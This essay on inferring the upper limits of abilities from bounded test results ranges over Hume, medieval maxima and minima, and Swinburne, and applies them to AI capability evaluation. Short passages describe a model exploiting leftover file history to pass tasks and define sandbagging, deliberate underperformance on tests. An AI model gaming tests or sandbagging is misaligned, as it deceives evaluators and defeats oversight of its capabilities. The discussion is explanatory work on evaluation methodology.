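# Inferring the upper limit of a system's abilities from bounded test performance

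## What it means for a system's ability to have an upper limit

Inferring an upper limit from test results means reasoning from what a system did on a finite number of tasks to the most it could do. The system may be a person, an animal, a machine or a computer program. Philosophers have argued over such inferences since antiquity, often about the powers of bodies or gods. Examiners face the same problem when a candidate answers every question correctly, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it when they want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

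Suppose a weightlifter has raised 100 kg and nobody has ever asked her to raise more. Her lift shows that she can raise at least 100 kg. It doesn't show that 100 kg is the most she can raise, because she has never failed at anything heavier. It also doesn't show whether there is any limit to what she can raise. People know there is one because of what they know about muscle and bone.

*Performance* is what a system actually did on given tasks under given conditions. In this example, the lifter raised 100 kg once, with a certain bar on a certain day. *Ability*, or capability, is what a system can do under stated conditions and with stated resources, whether or not it has done it. A *lower bound* is a level that the evidence shows the ability reaches or exceeds, and an *upper bound* is a level that the evidence shows it does not exceed. Let A be the greatest weight, in kilograms, that the lifter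 can raise. Her record shows that A ≥ 100. "At most 100 kg" is the further claim that A ≤ 100, and "any weight" implies that no such number A exists. The hard part is finding an upper bound close to A, since one that is far too high, such as ten tonnes, is certainly true but useless.

Declining to credit the lifter with more than 100 kg is also different from claiming that she would fail at 101 kg. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that when we know a cause only by its effect, we should credit it only with what is enough to produce that effect. His rule limits how much strength an observer may attribute to the lifter, but she may be able to lift more.

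### Why success and failure weigh differently

Raising 100 kg shows that the lifter could do it, at least on that day and with that bar, but dropping 120 kg does not show that she was unable to lift it. This is partly because a lower bound requires only that some attempt succeed, which one attempt can show. An upper bound requires that no attempt would succeed, and even a long list of failures leaves out the attempts that nobody made.

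Luck can make a success misleading evidence of ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in a thin sense, but had no control over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits Alfred Mele with separating this "simple" ability from an "intentional" one, which requires some control. For AI models, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the model's chance of success exceeds zero by some margin δ, which excludes lucky guesses. How large δ should be depends on the use. A success rate of one in a thousand is too low to be useful for bookkeeping, but it is alarming if people might ask the system for help with a weapon.

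A success can also mislead when the system cheats. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of file changes left by earlier attempts. Claude's success on those tasks partly showed an ability to find and use that history.

A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, but that doesn't mean she cannot putt. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court with no racquet cannot serve at that moment, but in a clear sense she still has the ability. A test may also suit one kind of candidate and not another. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a dog taking a written intelligence test that works well on humans. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read.

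With AI models, the instructions are often at fault. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grading program looked in one particular place. In some tasks, the evaluator METR told models to reach a stated score but graded them on exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

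Faulty grading can change a score greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, but the gain shows that 42% was far below the model's upper limit. The company's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than a lack of ability.

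Finally, the system may not be trying. A system that deliberately underperforms on a test is said to be *sandbagging*. Unwillingness can be hard to tell from inability, even in people. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose. Whether he "can" take one depends on whether we treat his aversion as fixed. Similarly, if an AI model refuses certain requests, an evaluator may ask what it will do as it stands or what it would do without the refusal.

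A *null result*, a test in which the tested ability did not appear, supports an upper bound only to the extent that evaluators have ruled out other explanations. Each explanation needs its own check. For example, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes all the graders. This shows that the task is solvable and the grading works, but not whether the model had enough time and suitable tools, or whether it was trying to succeed.

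### Limits and conditions

One family of philosophical theories treats ability as a restricted kind of possibility: a system can do a thing if it does it in some possible situation that meets a stated condition C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities points out, this is a template, and a theory has to fill in C before it is a theory of anything. Philosophers dispute whether any filling works for human agency in general. For tests, though, the template makes one thing easy to see. If everything that a narrow set of conditions allows is also allowed by a wider set, then the most a system can do under the narrow set cannot be greater than the most it can do under the wide one:

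A(narrow) ≤ A(wide)

A lower bound established under restricted conditions therefore still holds when the restrictions are removed. A lifter who can raise 100 kg without a belt can raise at least 100 kg when she is free to wear one. An upper bound may not hold after the same change, since a lifter who cannot raise 120 kg without a belt might raise it with one. It does hold when restrictions are added, so if she cannot raise 120 kg when free to wear a belt, she cannot raise it without one.

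AI evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the work of getting a system to show its best performance, through instructions, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best that any test could have obtained. A *harness* is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, used as a measure of how much computing it may use.

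The number of attempts is a condition too. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model acting in steps through a harness) that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, which is what matters to a company that wants an agent to serve customers. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%, which is what matters to someone who needs one working result and can tell when they have it.

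"The most this system can do" can mean at least three different limits, and many disagreements about test results probably come from mixing them up. The narrowest is what the system can do as tested, with its harness and token budget fixed. This is the right limit for a firm that will use a product exactly as the testers configured it. A wider limit is what the same model can do with better tools or more time. This is the one that matters when outsiders can access the model, because they can build their own harness and spend more than the testers did. A still wider limit is what the model can do after further training, which matters when anyone can download and modify it, or when its developer plans to keep improving it.

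The same distinctions apply to the lifter: what she can raise today in borrowed shoes, what she could raise with good equipment and a long rest, and what she could raise after two years with a coach. The last differs in kind from the others. Philosophers call an ability "narrow" if it depends only on a thing's internal constitution, so that two exact duplicates must share it. Training changes that constitution, but better tools do not. If a model succeeds only after more training, the training may have drawn out an existing ability or created a new one, and the success alone does not show which. A claim about the limit after training has to state how much training it allows, because otherwise it is hardly a claim about the original system.

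A single test with a mediocre harness thus gives a lower bound on all three limits. Even proof that the model could do no better with that harness gives an upper bound only on the limit of the system as tested.

### The greatest it can do, or the least it cannot

The idea that a limit defines a power goes back at least to Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. He observed that when people describe a power to lift or walk, they name its maximum, such as lifting a hundred talents or walking a hundred stades. Someone who can lift a hundred talents can also lift any smaller weight, and someone who cannot walk a thousand stades cannot walk any farther distance either.

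Aristotle considered an objection based on sight. A person who sees something a stade long need not see the small measures within it, whereas anyone who can see a dot can see larger things. He replied that the maximum may lie in the power or in its object, and that better sight is sight of a smaller body. In modern terms, tasks must be ordered by difficulty, and a larger object may make a task harder or easier. Given such an order, one genuine failure shows that the system can't do any harder task, which is why a finite test can produce an upper bound.

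Medieval logicians asked whether the limit of a power to act is the greatest thing it can do (*maximum quod sic*) or the least thing it cannot do (*minimum quod non*). William Heytesbury addressed the question at Oxford in the fourteenth century, in *On Maxima and Minima* (1984 in English). For a variable power, such as Socrates' power of lifting, he chose the least weight that Socrates cannot lift.

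A power can have an upper limit even when there is no greatest resistance it can overcome. *A tract De maximo et minimo according to Albert of Saxony* (Di Liscia, 2014) traces the argument for this to a work attributed to Heytesbury. Assume that a power overcomes any resistance smaller than itself, however small the difference. Let the power be 100, and suppose that 99 is the greatest resistance it can overcome. Adding half the difference to the resistance gives 99.5, which is still less than 100, so the power overcomes that too. The same step rules out 99.5 and every later candidate. The limit is therefore 100, the least resistance that the power cannot overcome. Albert of Saxony, who repeated the argument in the same century, added that such limits hold relative to "circumstances", including resistance, distance, time and speed.

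The puzzle has no practical effect in a gym whose plates come in half-kilogram steps, but it does distinguish two kinds of evidence. Successes raise the lower bound on the lifter's ability, A, and genuine failures reduce the upper bound. If she lifts 100 kg and truly cannot lift 120 kg, then 100 ≤ A < 120. Until she fails at some weight, her record gives only a lower bound.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Heytesbury*, Heytesbury also set conditions for a power to have a limit. There must be one range in which the power can act and another in which it cannot, with no overlap. A power that can manage one load must also be able to manage every smaller load. He excluded infinite powers, such as God's, because they have no boundary to assign.

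AI systems can break the requirement about smaller loads. Burden asks what to make of a chess computer that could beat a world champion and lose to an amateur. Such a machine's ability has no single stopping point on a scale of opponent strength. Its best win is still a lower bound of a sort, but its loss to the amateur is not an upper bound, because it has beaten someone far stronger.

A clerk who has learned long addition has a method that works for sums of any length. The method can reasonably be called unlimited, provided that paper and time can grow with the problem. But a clerk with only one sheet of paper can only add numbers up to some length, so it would be false to call that clerk's ability unlimited.

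### What evaluators mean by ability

AI testing has no agreed scale comparable to kilograms. Burden contrasts reporting a system's test score with inferring a property of the system that explains the score. In a maze test, the score might be the percentage of mazes solved, and the property might be the largest maze the system reliably solves. Using bigger mazes lowers the percentage without changing the property. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, compare several accounts of what such a property could be, most of them borrowed from the testing of people. Three of these accounts give "upper limit" quite different meanings.

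In the simplest account, ability is the average score a system would get on questions drawn from a given pool. The observed score is this true score plus random error, an assumption behind the percentages reported for nearly all published AI tests. An upper limit on ability is then an upper limit on the average, for example 82%. It doesn't show how the system would do on harder questions outside the pool.

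A second account treats ability as a latent trait, a hidden quantity θ. A higher θ raises the chance of a correct answer, and a harder question lowers it. The upper limit is the highest θ that is plausible given the system's answers. In the usual formula, the chance of success shrinks as questions get harder but never reaches zero, so "it cannot do this" must mean that the chance is below a threshold the evaluator chooses.

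In the third account, a system's ability is the set of listed skills it has mastered, and the skills it lacks set its upper limit. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. A system with both skills may still make a mistake, and a system lacking either may still guess correctly. But if it can't subtract, getting better at addition won't raise its success rate on that question above the guessing rate. In a variant where any one of several skills is enough, lacking one doesn't limit the system if it has another. In both versions, researchers draw up the list, so the account can't identify a missing skill that they forgot to include.

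The choice of account affects the results as well as how they are described. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks. The models ranked mostly the same under the average-score and latent-trait accounts. But one model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm-detection task, and under the latent-trait account its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder.

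In their standard forms these accounts all treat departures from true ability as random noise that averages out. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models violate this assumption systematically. The wording of a question, the settings of the model and the surrounding context each push scores in a consistent direction, so a more realistic equation for the score on one question is

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

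Asking ten thousand questions instead of a hundred reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the effect of settings or context that all the questions share. If an evaluator uses the same badly chosen instructions for all ten thousand, the score can be very precise and still be well below what the model can do.

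## Philosophical argument: how much of a cause can be read from its effect

The rule of proportion comes from an argument about God. Many eighteenth-century writers held that the order of nature proves a divine designer, and some inferred from this that the designer would reward virtue and punish vice more fully in another life. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked whether the second conclusion follows from the first.

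In Section XI of the book, a dialogue, the narrator's friend gives a speech as the ancient philosopher Epicurus, whom the Athenians have accused of denying divine providence. The friend grants, for the sake of argument, that the gods made the world. But his accusers know about the gods only by reasoning from the world to its makers, so he says they may credit the gods with no more than making the world requires.

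### The scale and the painter

The friend argues that anyone who infers a cause from an effect may ascribe to the cause only those qualities that are "exactly sufficient to produce the effect". If the proposed cause is too weak to produce the effect, we must either reject it or ascribe further qualities to it, but any qualities beyond those the effect requires are conjecture.

His example is a pair of scales. If a ten-ounce body in one pan rises, the counterweight in the other must exceed ten ounces, but the rise is no reason to think that it exceeds a hundred. The observation establishes only a lower bound of ten ounces.

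His second example is the Greek painter Zeuxis. Someone who has seen one of Zeuxis's pictures can safely credit him with the talent and taste it displays, but cannot know from the picture that he was also a sculptor or an architect. This example concerns a different quality, rather than more of the same quality as in the scale example. Sculpture is a different skill from painting, so even if we knew exactly how well Zeuxis could paint, we still wouldn't know whether he could carve.

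The friend then argues that his accusers cannot get around this rule by reasoning from the world to Jupiter, and then from Jupiter to the better world they think such a god would make. If they have credited Jupiter with only the qualities needed to make this world, those qualities give them no grounds for inferring a better one. Any new effect they infer must depend on something they have added to him beyond what this world required.

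In a note, Hume extends the rule to the assumption that a cause will keep acting with the same power as before. He calls even this "a very arbitrary supposition", because the first effect contains no trace of what the cause will do at another time or place. On this reading, the rule would not even let us expect the counterweight to raise the same ten ounces this afternoon, and a lower bound would hold only for the occasion on which someone established it. This is much stricter than the scale example suggests, and most of the later problems with the rule come from it.

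### What the rule leaves open

As with the weightlifter, the rule forbids affirming more power but doesn't justify denying it. A counterweight of 11 ounces and one of 5,000 ounces would both lift the ten-ounce body, so the lift supports neither the claim that the counterweight exceeds 100 ounces nor the claim that it doesn't.

The friend "freely" allows that the divinity may well have attributes that nobody has ever seen in use, but he rejects any reason to infer them. Earlier, he says that the gods possess "that precise degree of power, intelligence, and benevolence" which appears in their work, and this sounds like an upper bound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume takes a similar approach to religion in general and would not infer what a thing really is from the limits of what we can know about it.

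Beaudoin (1999), in *On Some Criticisms of Hume's Principle of Proportioning Cause to Effect*, describes a case where the effect gives an upper bound on the cause. If the two pans of a balance hang level, the unknown object weighs the same as the known one, since a heavier object would have tipped the scale. But if a ten-ounce object rises, any heavier object in the other pan would have had the same visible result. An effect therefore puts an upper limit on a cause's power only if a stronger cause would have produced a different effect.

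There are cases in between. Suppose the observer also times the pan. On an ideal balance, with equal arms and no weight of its own, the heavier pan starts to fall with an acceleration of

g × (W − 10) / (W + 10)

where g is the acceleration of free fall. That is about 0.33g for a counterweight of 20 ounces, 0.82g for 100 ounces and 0.98g for 1,000. Even a rough measurement would tell 20 ounces from 100. Telling 1,000 ounces from 5,000 would need a very good one, because the second figure is about 0.996g. So a richer observation can produce an upper bound where a bare "it rose" cannot, though it becomes less useful as the counterweight gets heavier.

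To infer the limit of an agent's abilities from what it made, we also need to know that it was not holding back. Beaudoin points out that if God had to exert himself fully in every act of creation, much as Leibniz thought God must always do his best, the world would show the most that God could do. Hume thought we have no information about whether God was holding back.

### The building and the footprint

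When the speech ends, the narrator objects that we break this rule all the time and are right to do so. If you saw a half-finished building surrounded by bricks, mortar and masons' tools, you would infer that someone had designed it and that it would soon be finished. If you saw a single human footprint on a beach, you would conclude that a man had passed and had also left a print of his other foot, which the sea or sand had then wiped out. In each case you reason from an effect to its cause, and then from that cause to an effect you have not seen. The narrator asks why we should not treat the world as a half-finished building and expect its designer to complete it.

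The friend answers that we know builders and feet from elsewhere. We have watched people form plans and carry them out, so when we know something is a person's work, we can draw "a hundred inferences" about what that person will do next. The footprint alone proves only that some object of that shape pressed into the sand. We infer the second foot from what we know about human bodies, and the missing print from what we know about walking and tides. We rely on a great deal of other experience when we reason from the cause back to its effects, even though the reasoning looks like one continuous chain.

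In the friend's view, the Deity is different because he is "a single being in the universe" and belongs to no species whose other members we have met, so we have no other experience to draw on.

According to the exchange, we may credit a cause with more than its effect requires when it belongs to a kind we have already observed and things of that kind usually have more. Beaudoin's example is a grown man called Joseph, of whom we know only that he lifted a magazine from the floor onto his desk. We may credit him with more strength than that took, because grown men usually have more. Beaudoin adds that knowledge about the effect can also justify extrapolating. Nobody told the walker on the beach that a man had been there, but the walker can still extrapolate, knowing that prints of this sort normally come from creatures with two feet.

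Belonging to a known kind may not be enough, however. In an earlier note, on testimony about miracles, Hume discusses people in hot countries who have never seen water freeze. The inhabitants of Sumatra know water well, but their experience gives them no reason to expect ice, because cooling water does not thicken gradually but hardens all at once at the freezing point. Hume says that putting water in a climate they have never known is making "a new experiment", whose result is always uncertain. Someone in Sumatra could extrapolate correctly from warm water to cool water, but would go wrong by extending the same pattern to a Moscow winter, even though the substance is the same. So the earlier observations need to cover the relevant conditions as well as the relevant kind of thing.

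### A cause with no parallel

The narrator ends by doubting an assumption both sides had made, that a cause like the one in the speech can be "known only by its effect". He says we infer one thing from another only after finding the two kinds constantly joined. If an effect were entirely singular and resembled nothing we had ever met, he does not see how we could form any conjecture about its cause.

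This is more radical than the rule of proportion, which lets us credit an unknown cause with enough power to produce its effect. If the narrator is right, we can't infer even that lower bound for a truly singular cause.

His doubt applies even to the scale, which looks like the plainest case in the dialogue. We conclude that W > 10 because we know how balances work. Someone who had never seen one could not tell whether the pan went up because of a weight on the other side, a magnet above it or a hidden thread. The lower bound therefore also depends on knowledge about a kind of thing, in this case the kind of instrument. It seems to follow from the observation alone because nobody disputes how balances behave, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how heavy counterweights tend to be.

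The narrator observes that the doubt also counts against the friend's opponents, who take the universe, an effect without parallel, as proof of a cause that is without parallel too. He leaves his friend to work out the consequences.

### Would the rule put an end to science?

The best-known attack on the rule is Richard Swinburne's *The Argument from Design* (1968), which defends a version of the design argument. Swinburne agreed that the argument does not by itself show that God is all-powerful or perfectly good. But he thought the rule was plainly false as an account of how we reason about the world, and that if everyone adopted it, they would have to give up science. A scientist who said only that the cause of an event E had "E-producing characteristics" would add nothing to our knowledge. Explaining E means proposing, on reasonable grounds, that its cause has other characteristics as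 well.

One of his examples is the theory of gases. Moving billiard balls produce certain pressures on the walls of a container, and gases produce similar pressures. With no better explanation available, physicists concluded that gases consist of particles that are like billiard balls except where the evidence requires a difference, such as in size. They had not seen these particles, and the pressure alone does not strictly require the particles to be so similar to billiard balls.

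Swinburne's principle reverses the burden of proof. Under it, we assume that an unknown cause has all the features of the familiar thing it resembles until evidence takes some away, whereas the rule of proportion allows only the features the effect requires. Swinburne accepted that the inference gets weaker as the differences accumulate. For example, nineteenth-century physicists explained light by supposing that an elastic solid, the aether, filled space, but they had to give it so many properties unlike those of any ordinary solid that they came to think the argument for it very weak.

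In making the objection, Swinburne quotes Hume's first wording of the rule, which covers any inference from an effect to a cause. In the next paragraph Hume restricts the rule to causes known only by their effects, and Beaudoin defends this narrower version. Few of the causes that scientists study are known only by their effects. For example, an astronomer who sees a planet deflect an asteroid also knows about other planets and about falling objects on Earth.

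Still, the strict note is hard to reconcile with science. Beaudoin, pressing the objection on Swinburne's behalf, supposes that a planet accelerates an asteroid three miles wide on the last Tuesday of May 1990. Strictly, this effect requires only a power to accelerate three-mile asteroids in that region on that Tuesday. Nobody could predict anything else from knowing about such a power.

His solution is to read "requisite" as "needed for an adequate explanation". An adequate explanation should tell us something about how the cause works, and it should extend to other cases. Earth has accelerated pencils as well as asteroids. To explain all these effects together, we have to credit Earth with a general power to accelerate anything that has mass, including asteroids twice as heavy as any yet observed. Doore (1980), in *The Argument From Design*, which mostly sides with Hume, similarly holds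 that any extra characteristics we give an unobserved cause should help to explain or predict other cases.

Beaudoin admits that this departs from Hume's stricter version, and he doesn't try to prove that we are entitled to prefer explanations that unify many cases. He is left with a milder rule, under which we may extrapolate as far as a good explanation of everything we have seen requires. Someone who wants to keep the strict rule of the note has to accept Swinburne's conclusion and the loss that comes with it.

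Even under the milder rule, similar records can support opposite conclusions. Every object observed near Earth has fallen, whatever its mass, and we infer that heavier ones would fall too. The weightlifter has raised every bar she was given, but we don't infer that she could raise unlimited weight. Beaudoin's reason is that every agent we have known has had an upper limit.

Swinburne also answered the doubt about singular causes by arguing that whether a thing is unique depends on how we describe it. The universe is the only one we know of, but it can also be described as a number of material bodies in empty space, like the solar system. Cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about it, and anthropologists do the same for the origins of the human race, although they know of only one human race.

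This does seem to show that we can draw inferences about a cause even if it is one of a kind under some description. But the inference then depends on which description we choose. The counterweight might be described as "a weight from a jeweller's set", "a lump of iron" or "an object small enough to fit in a pan", and objects over a hundred ounces are much rarer in the first group than in the second. A cause belongs to many kinds, and the condition for extrapolating does not determine which one to use.

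In a later essay, Swinburne (2012), in *Why Hume and Kant were mistaken in rejecting natural theology*, set out what he thinks should replace Hume's requirement of constant conjunction. Evidence makes a hypothesis probable to the extent that the hypothesis predicts the evidence, fits what we know about neighbouring matters, is simple, and doesn't claim too much. A hypothesis about an unobservable cause, or about the only one of its kind, can do well by these standards. (He also holds that an unlimited quantity can be simpler than a very large finite one, an idea he uses in arguing for God.)

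In the scale example, the first standard cannot distinguish between values of W above ten ounces. "W is 20" and "W is 500" predict equally well that the body will rise, so any reason to prefer one must come from the other standards, and therefore from outside the trial.

### The scale in probabilities

Probability theory gives an exact form to this last point. Suppose that before the trial an observer has some probability for each possible range of W. Anything heavier than a hundred ounces is also heavier than ten, so the probability that W exceeds a hundred, given that it exceeds ten, is

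P(W > 100 | W > 10) = P(W > 100) / P(W > 10)

The observer assigned both probabilities on the right before looking at the scale. Seeing the pan rise is the reason to divide one by the other, but it doesn't supply either value.

The result depends heavily on those earlier probabilities. In the first of three examples, the counterweight is equally likely to have any weight from 0 to 1,000 ounces, so P(W > 100) is 0.9 and P(W > 10) is 0.99. In the second, heavy weights are rarer, and the chance that W exceeds w ounces is 1/w for any w of at least 1. In the third, they are rarer still, and the chance is 1/w². The last column of the table gives the weight u for which P(W > u | W > 10) is 0.05, so the observer can be 95% confident that W is at most u.

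| Probabilities before the trial | Chance that W > 100, before | Chance that W > 100, after | 95% upper limit on W, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal from 0 to 1,000 ounces | 0.90 | 0.91 | about 951 ounces |
| P(W > w) = 1/w | 0.01 | 0.10 | 200 ounces |
| P(W > w) = 1/w² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 45 ounces |

All three observers saw the same pan rise, but one is now fairly sure that the counterweight exceeds a hundred ounces, and another is 99% sure that it does not.

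In each row the trial raised the chance that W exceeds a hundred, by a factor of about 1.01, 10 and 100 respectively. So if a "reason" is anything that makes a claim more probable, Hume was wrong to say that the rise can never be a reason to think the counterweight exceeds a hundred ounces, because the rise rules out the light weights and shares their probability among the rest. But the rise doesn't favour very heavy weights over moderately heavy ones, and I think this part of Hume's claim holds. If an observer thought 50 ounces four times as likely as 500 before the trial, it is still four times as likely afterwards.

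For a familiar kind of cause, the earlier probabilities can come from counting. Suppose the counterweight came at random from a shop's set, in which 50 weights exceed ten ounces and five of those exceed a hundred. Given that W exceeds ten ounces, the probability that it exceeds a hundred is 5/50, or 0.1. If the heaviest weight in the shop is instead 80 ounces, that probability is zero and W is certainly at most 80. This upper bound comes entirely from the shop's inventory. The friend makes the same point about builders and feet, without numbers.

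Without an inventory, there is more than one way to treat all possibilities as equally likely, and the answer depends on which is used. If every weight from 0 to 1,000 ounces is equally likely, the probability that the weight exceeds 100 ounces, given that the pan rose, is 0.91. If the range runs to 10,000 ounces, it is 0.99, and if it stops at 200, it is 0.53. The probability could also be spread equally over orders of magnitude, with the same chance for 1 to 10 ounces, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. The rising pan then eliminates the first band and leaves the other two equally likely, so the answer is 0.5. Each of these could pass for a neutral starting point, and the trial gives no reason to prefer one. An observer has the same problem with any cause of no known kind.

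More trials help only if they are harder. On a reliable balance, raising the same 10 ounces a thousand times gives no more evidence about W than raising it once. Raising 50 ounces increases the chance that W exceeds 100 ounces to about 0.95 in the first row of the table, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third.

Even a long run of increasingly hard trials may not reveal a limit. Suppose the counterweight has raised w ounces, and the observer asks whether it could raise twice as much. In the second row, the chance is one half, whether w is ten ounces or ten thousand. In the first row, it falls from about 0.99 at ten ounces to 0.33 at 400 and zero at 500, but only because the observer assumed from the start that no counterweight exceeds 1,000 ounces.

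## Philosophical argument: from finite evidence to unlimited attributes

When the counterweight raises a body, however heavy, the trial sets only a finite lower bound on the counterweight's weight. The claim that it could raise any body covers infinitely many trials, and nobody can run more than a few of them. Theologians have made claims of this kind about God, and most people make one without noticing when they say that someone can add.

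### Infinite power

One way to argue for an infinite cause is to start from an infinite effect. In *Physics*, Aristotle took the motion of the heavens to be eternal and argued that nothing finite could sustain it. He reasoned that a small part of a finite mover would move a small part of a finite body in less time than the whole task takes, and so in a finite time. Since a finite number of such parts makes up the whole mover and the whole body, he concluded that the total time must also be finite, so a finite mover could not cause eternal motion.

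Aristotle also argued that no finite body can contain an infinite force. A greater force does the same work in less time. If an infinite force took some definite time to push a thing, a large enough finite force could push it in the same time, and then a finite force would equal an infinite one. He had already argued that infinite bodies do not exist, so he concluded that the first mover has no size.

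None of this breaks the rule of proportion, because the effect is itself infinite. But nobody had observed an eternal motion. Astronomers had watched the sky turn for some centuries, and Aristotle inferred that the motion was eternal from his other arguments about time and change. The inference also depends on his theory of motion. In Newton's mechanics, a moving body that nothing slows down keeps moving forever, so a single finite push could have an endless effect.

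In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defended reasoning from finite effects to God in the article *Whether it can be demonstrated that God exists?* of his *Summa Theologiae*. An objector there argues that God's effects cannot prove he exists, because they are finite and so out of proportion to an infinite God. Aquinas replies that any effect shows that it has a cause, though an effect out of proportion to its cause cannot give perfect knowledge of it. Later in the book, he argues that God's existence is infinite because nothing restricts it, and that God's power is infinite because it is as great as his existence. This argument does not depend on how impressive the world is.

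In that later discussion, Aquinas also asks whether a power's effects must show its full extent. He thinks they do when cause and effect are of the same kind. For example, the human power to beget can produce nothing greater than a human. When the cause is of a higher kind, its effect shows only part of its power. This explains how an infinite cause could have a finite effect, but it gives no reason to infer such a cause from the effect.

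In part V of the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Hume applied the rule of proportion to infinity. Cleanthes, who defends the design argument, says that like effects prove like causes. Philo, the sceptic, replies that Cleanthes must then give up any claim that God is infinite, because the world, as far as we know it, is not infinite.

Philo also uses the scale to question whether an effect has a single cause. When a body rises, we know the other pan holds enough weight, but not whether that weight is one object or several. If the weight required is far greater than any single object we have seen, several objects are more likely. He has a similar doubt about skill, since a fine ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied a design others had improved over centuries. So even the lower bound may apply only to everything that contributed to the effect taken together, and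 not to any one agent.

Immanuel Kant respected the design argument more, but he set much the same limit to it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he held that the order of the world could at most prove an architect hampered by material he did not make, not a creator on whom everything depends. Descriptions such as "very great" and "immeasurable" also leave the architect's greatness indefinite, because they only compare him with the observer. The only definite description is that of a being with all possible perfection. But nobody can claim to see how the observed size of the world relates to omnipotence, and Kant concluded: "To advance to absolute totality by the empirical road is utterly impossible."

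Kant thought that people who seem to prove an unlimited being from the order in nature have switched arguments partway. They begin with observed order and come to admire a great designer. Then they argue that the order might not have existed, that something must therefore exist necessarily, and that a necessary being must contain all reality. The last steps rely on concepts, so further observation of nature would not strengthen them.

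Kant was asking for more than a lower bound, since "more than ten ounces" is already definite. His objection applies to anyone who treats a very large lower bound as nearly infinite, because a counterweight of a million ounces is as far from unlimited as one of eleven.

### Is "unlimited" the simplest hypothesis?

Swinburne argues that an unlimited cause is the simplest, and therefore the most probable, of the causes that would explain the world equally well, though he accepts that the world does not strictly require one. In Swinburne (2010), *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, simplicity means few things, few properties and few kinds of property, where the properties are close to ordinary experience and the relations between them are mathematically simple. Scientists prefer a law of gravity with r² to one with r^2.00000000001, even if both fit every measurement. Swinburne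 thinks we should prefer "no limit" to some particular huge limit for a similar reason. We can grasp "all" or "zero limits" more easily than any particular large number, and a specific limit is an extra detail that would need explaining.

One of Swinburne's examples shows how much this depends on our having no other relevant knowledge. A man walks one mile one day and two miles another, both at three miles an hour. Swinburne says we should credit him with a single lasting power to walk *at least* two miles in a day at that speed, because one general power is simpler than two separate ones. He does not credit the man with a power to walk any distance, although by his standard "any distance" is simpler than "up to 23 miles". What we know about legs rules it out. In the case of God, Swinburne holds, the theory covers the whole universe and so has little or no neighbouring evidence to fit, which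 means we have to judge it mainly by its simplicity.

*Is theism a simple hypothesis?* (Miller 2015) collects the objections to Swinburne's view and defends a version of it. Jeremy Gwiazda argued that a person can understand a googolplex, an enormous finite number, without understanding infinity, so neither idea is more basic. M. C. Bradley pointed out that infinite power also raises a question, namely why it is not finite. Herman Philipse doubted that this sort of simplicity is a guide to truth at all.

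The historical evidence for Swinburne's principle is mixed. He cites medieval thinkers who thought light travels infinitely fast, and Newton, in whose theory gravity acts instantly. Miller adds that scientists long assumed the universe was infinitely old. Light turned out to have a finite speed, as does gravity in Einstein's theory, and most cosmologists now trace the universe as we know it to a hot, dense state some 14 billion years ago. Miller answers that these hypotheses were still reasonable on the evidence of the time. That is a fair defence of the scientists, but a principle meant to pick out true hypotheses should lose some credit when the examples used to support it prove false. Miller's better example is the range of gravity and electromagnetism, to which physicists assign no limit.

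A hypothesis can also be simpler than each of its rivals and still be improbable. Mark Wynn argued that there is only one way to have unlimited power but endless ways to fall short of it. Suppose that "no limit" starts with a probability of 0.01, and that each of a thousand possible limits starts with 0.00099. "No limit" is then about ten times as probable as any particular limit, yet the probability that there is some limit is 0.99. Each success eliminates the limits below it, but even if successes eliminated 900 of the thousand, the probability of "no limit" would rise only to about 0.09. For Swinburne's argument to work, simplicity must make "no limit" more probable than all the finite limits combined.

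Counting properties is also hard. Langtry (2011) notes in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* that being a bachelor could count as two properties (unmarried, a man) or as four (unmarried, adult, male, human). Unlimited attributes can also conflict. Swinburne argues that a perfectly free and omnipotent person cannot know in advance everything he will choose to do. He therefore restricts God's knowledge to necessary truths and truths about the past, and has to argue that this combination is simpler than unlimited knowledge with less freedom.

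### A rule for every case

Adding looks like a much safer example of an unlimited ability. Anyone who has learned to add seems to have grasped something that determines the answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody will ever write down. Saul Kripke attacked this idea in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his argument.

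Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus by "plus", the correct answer to the new question is 5.

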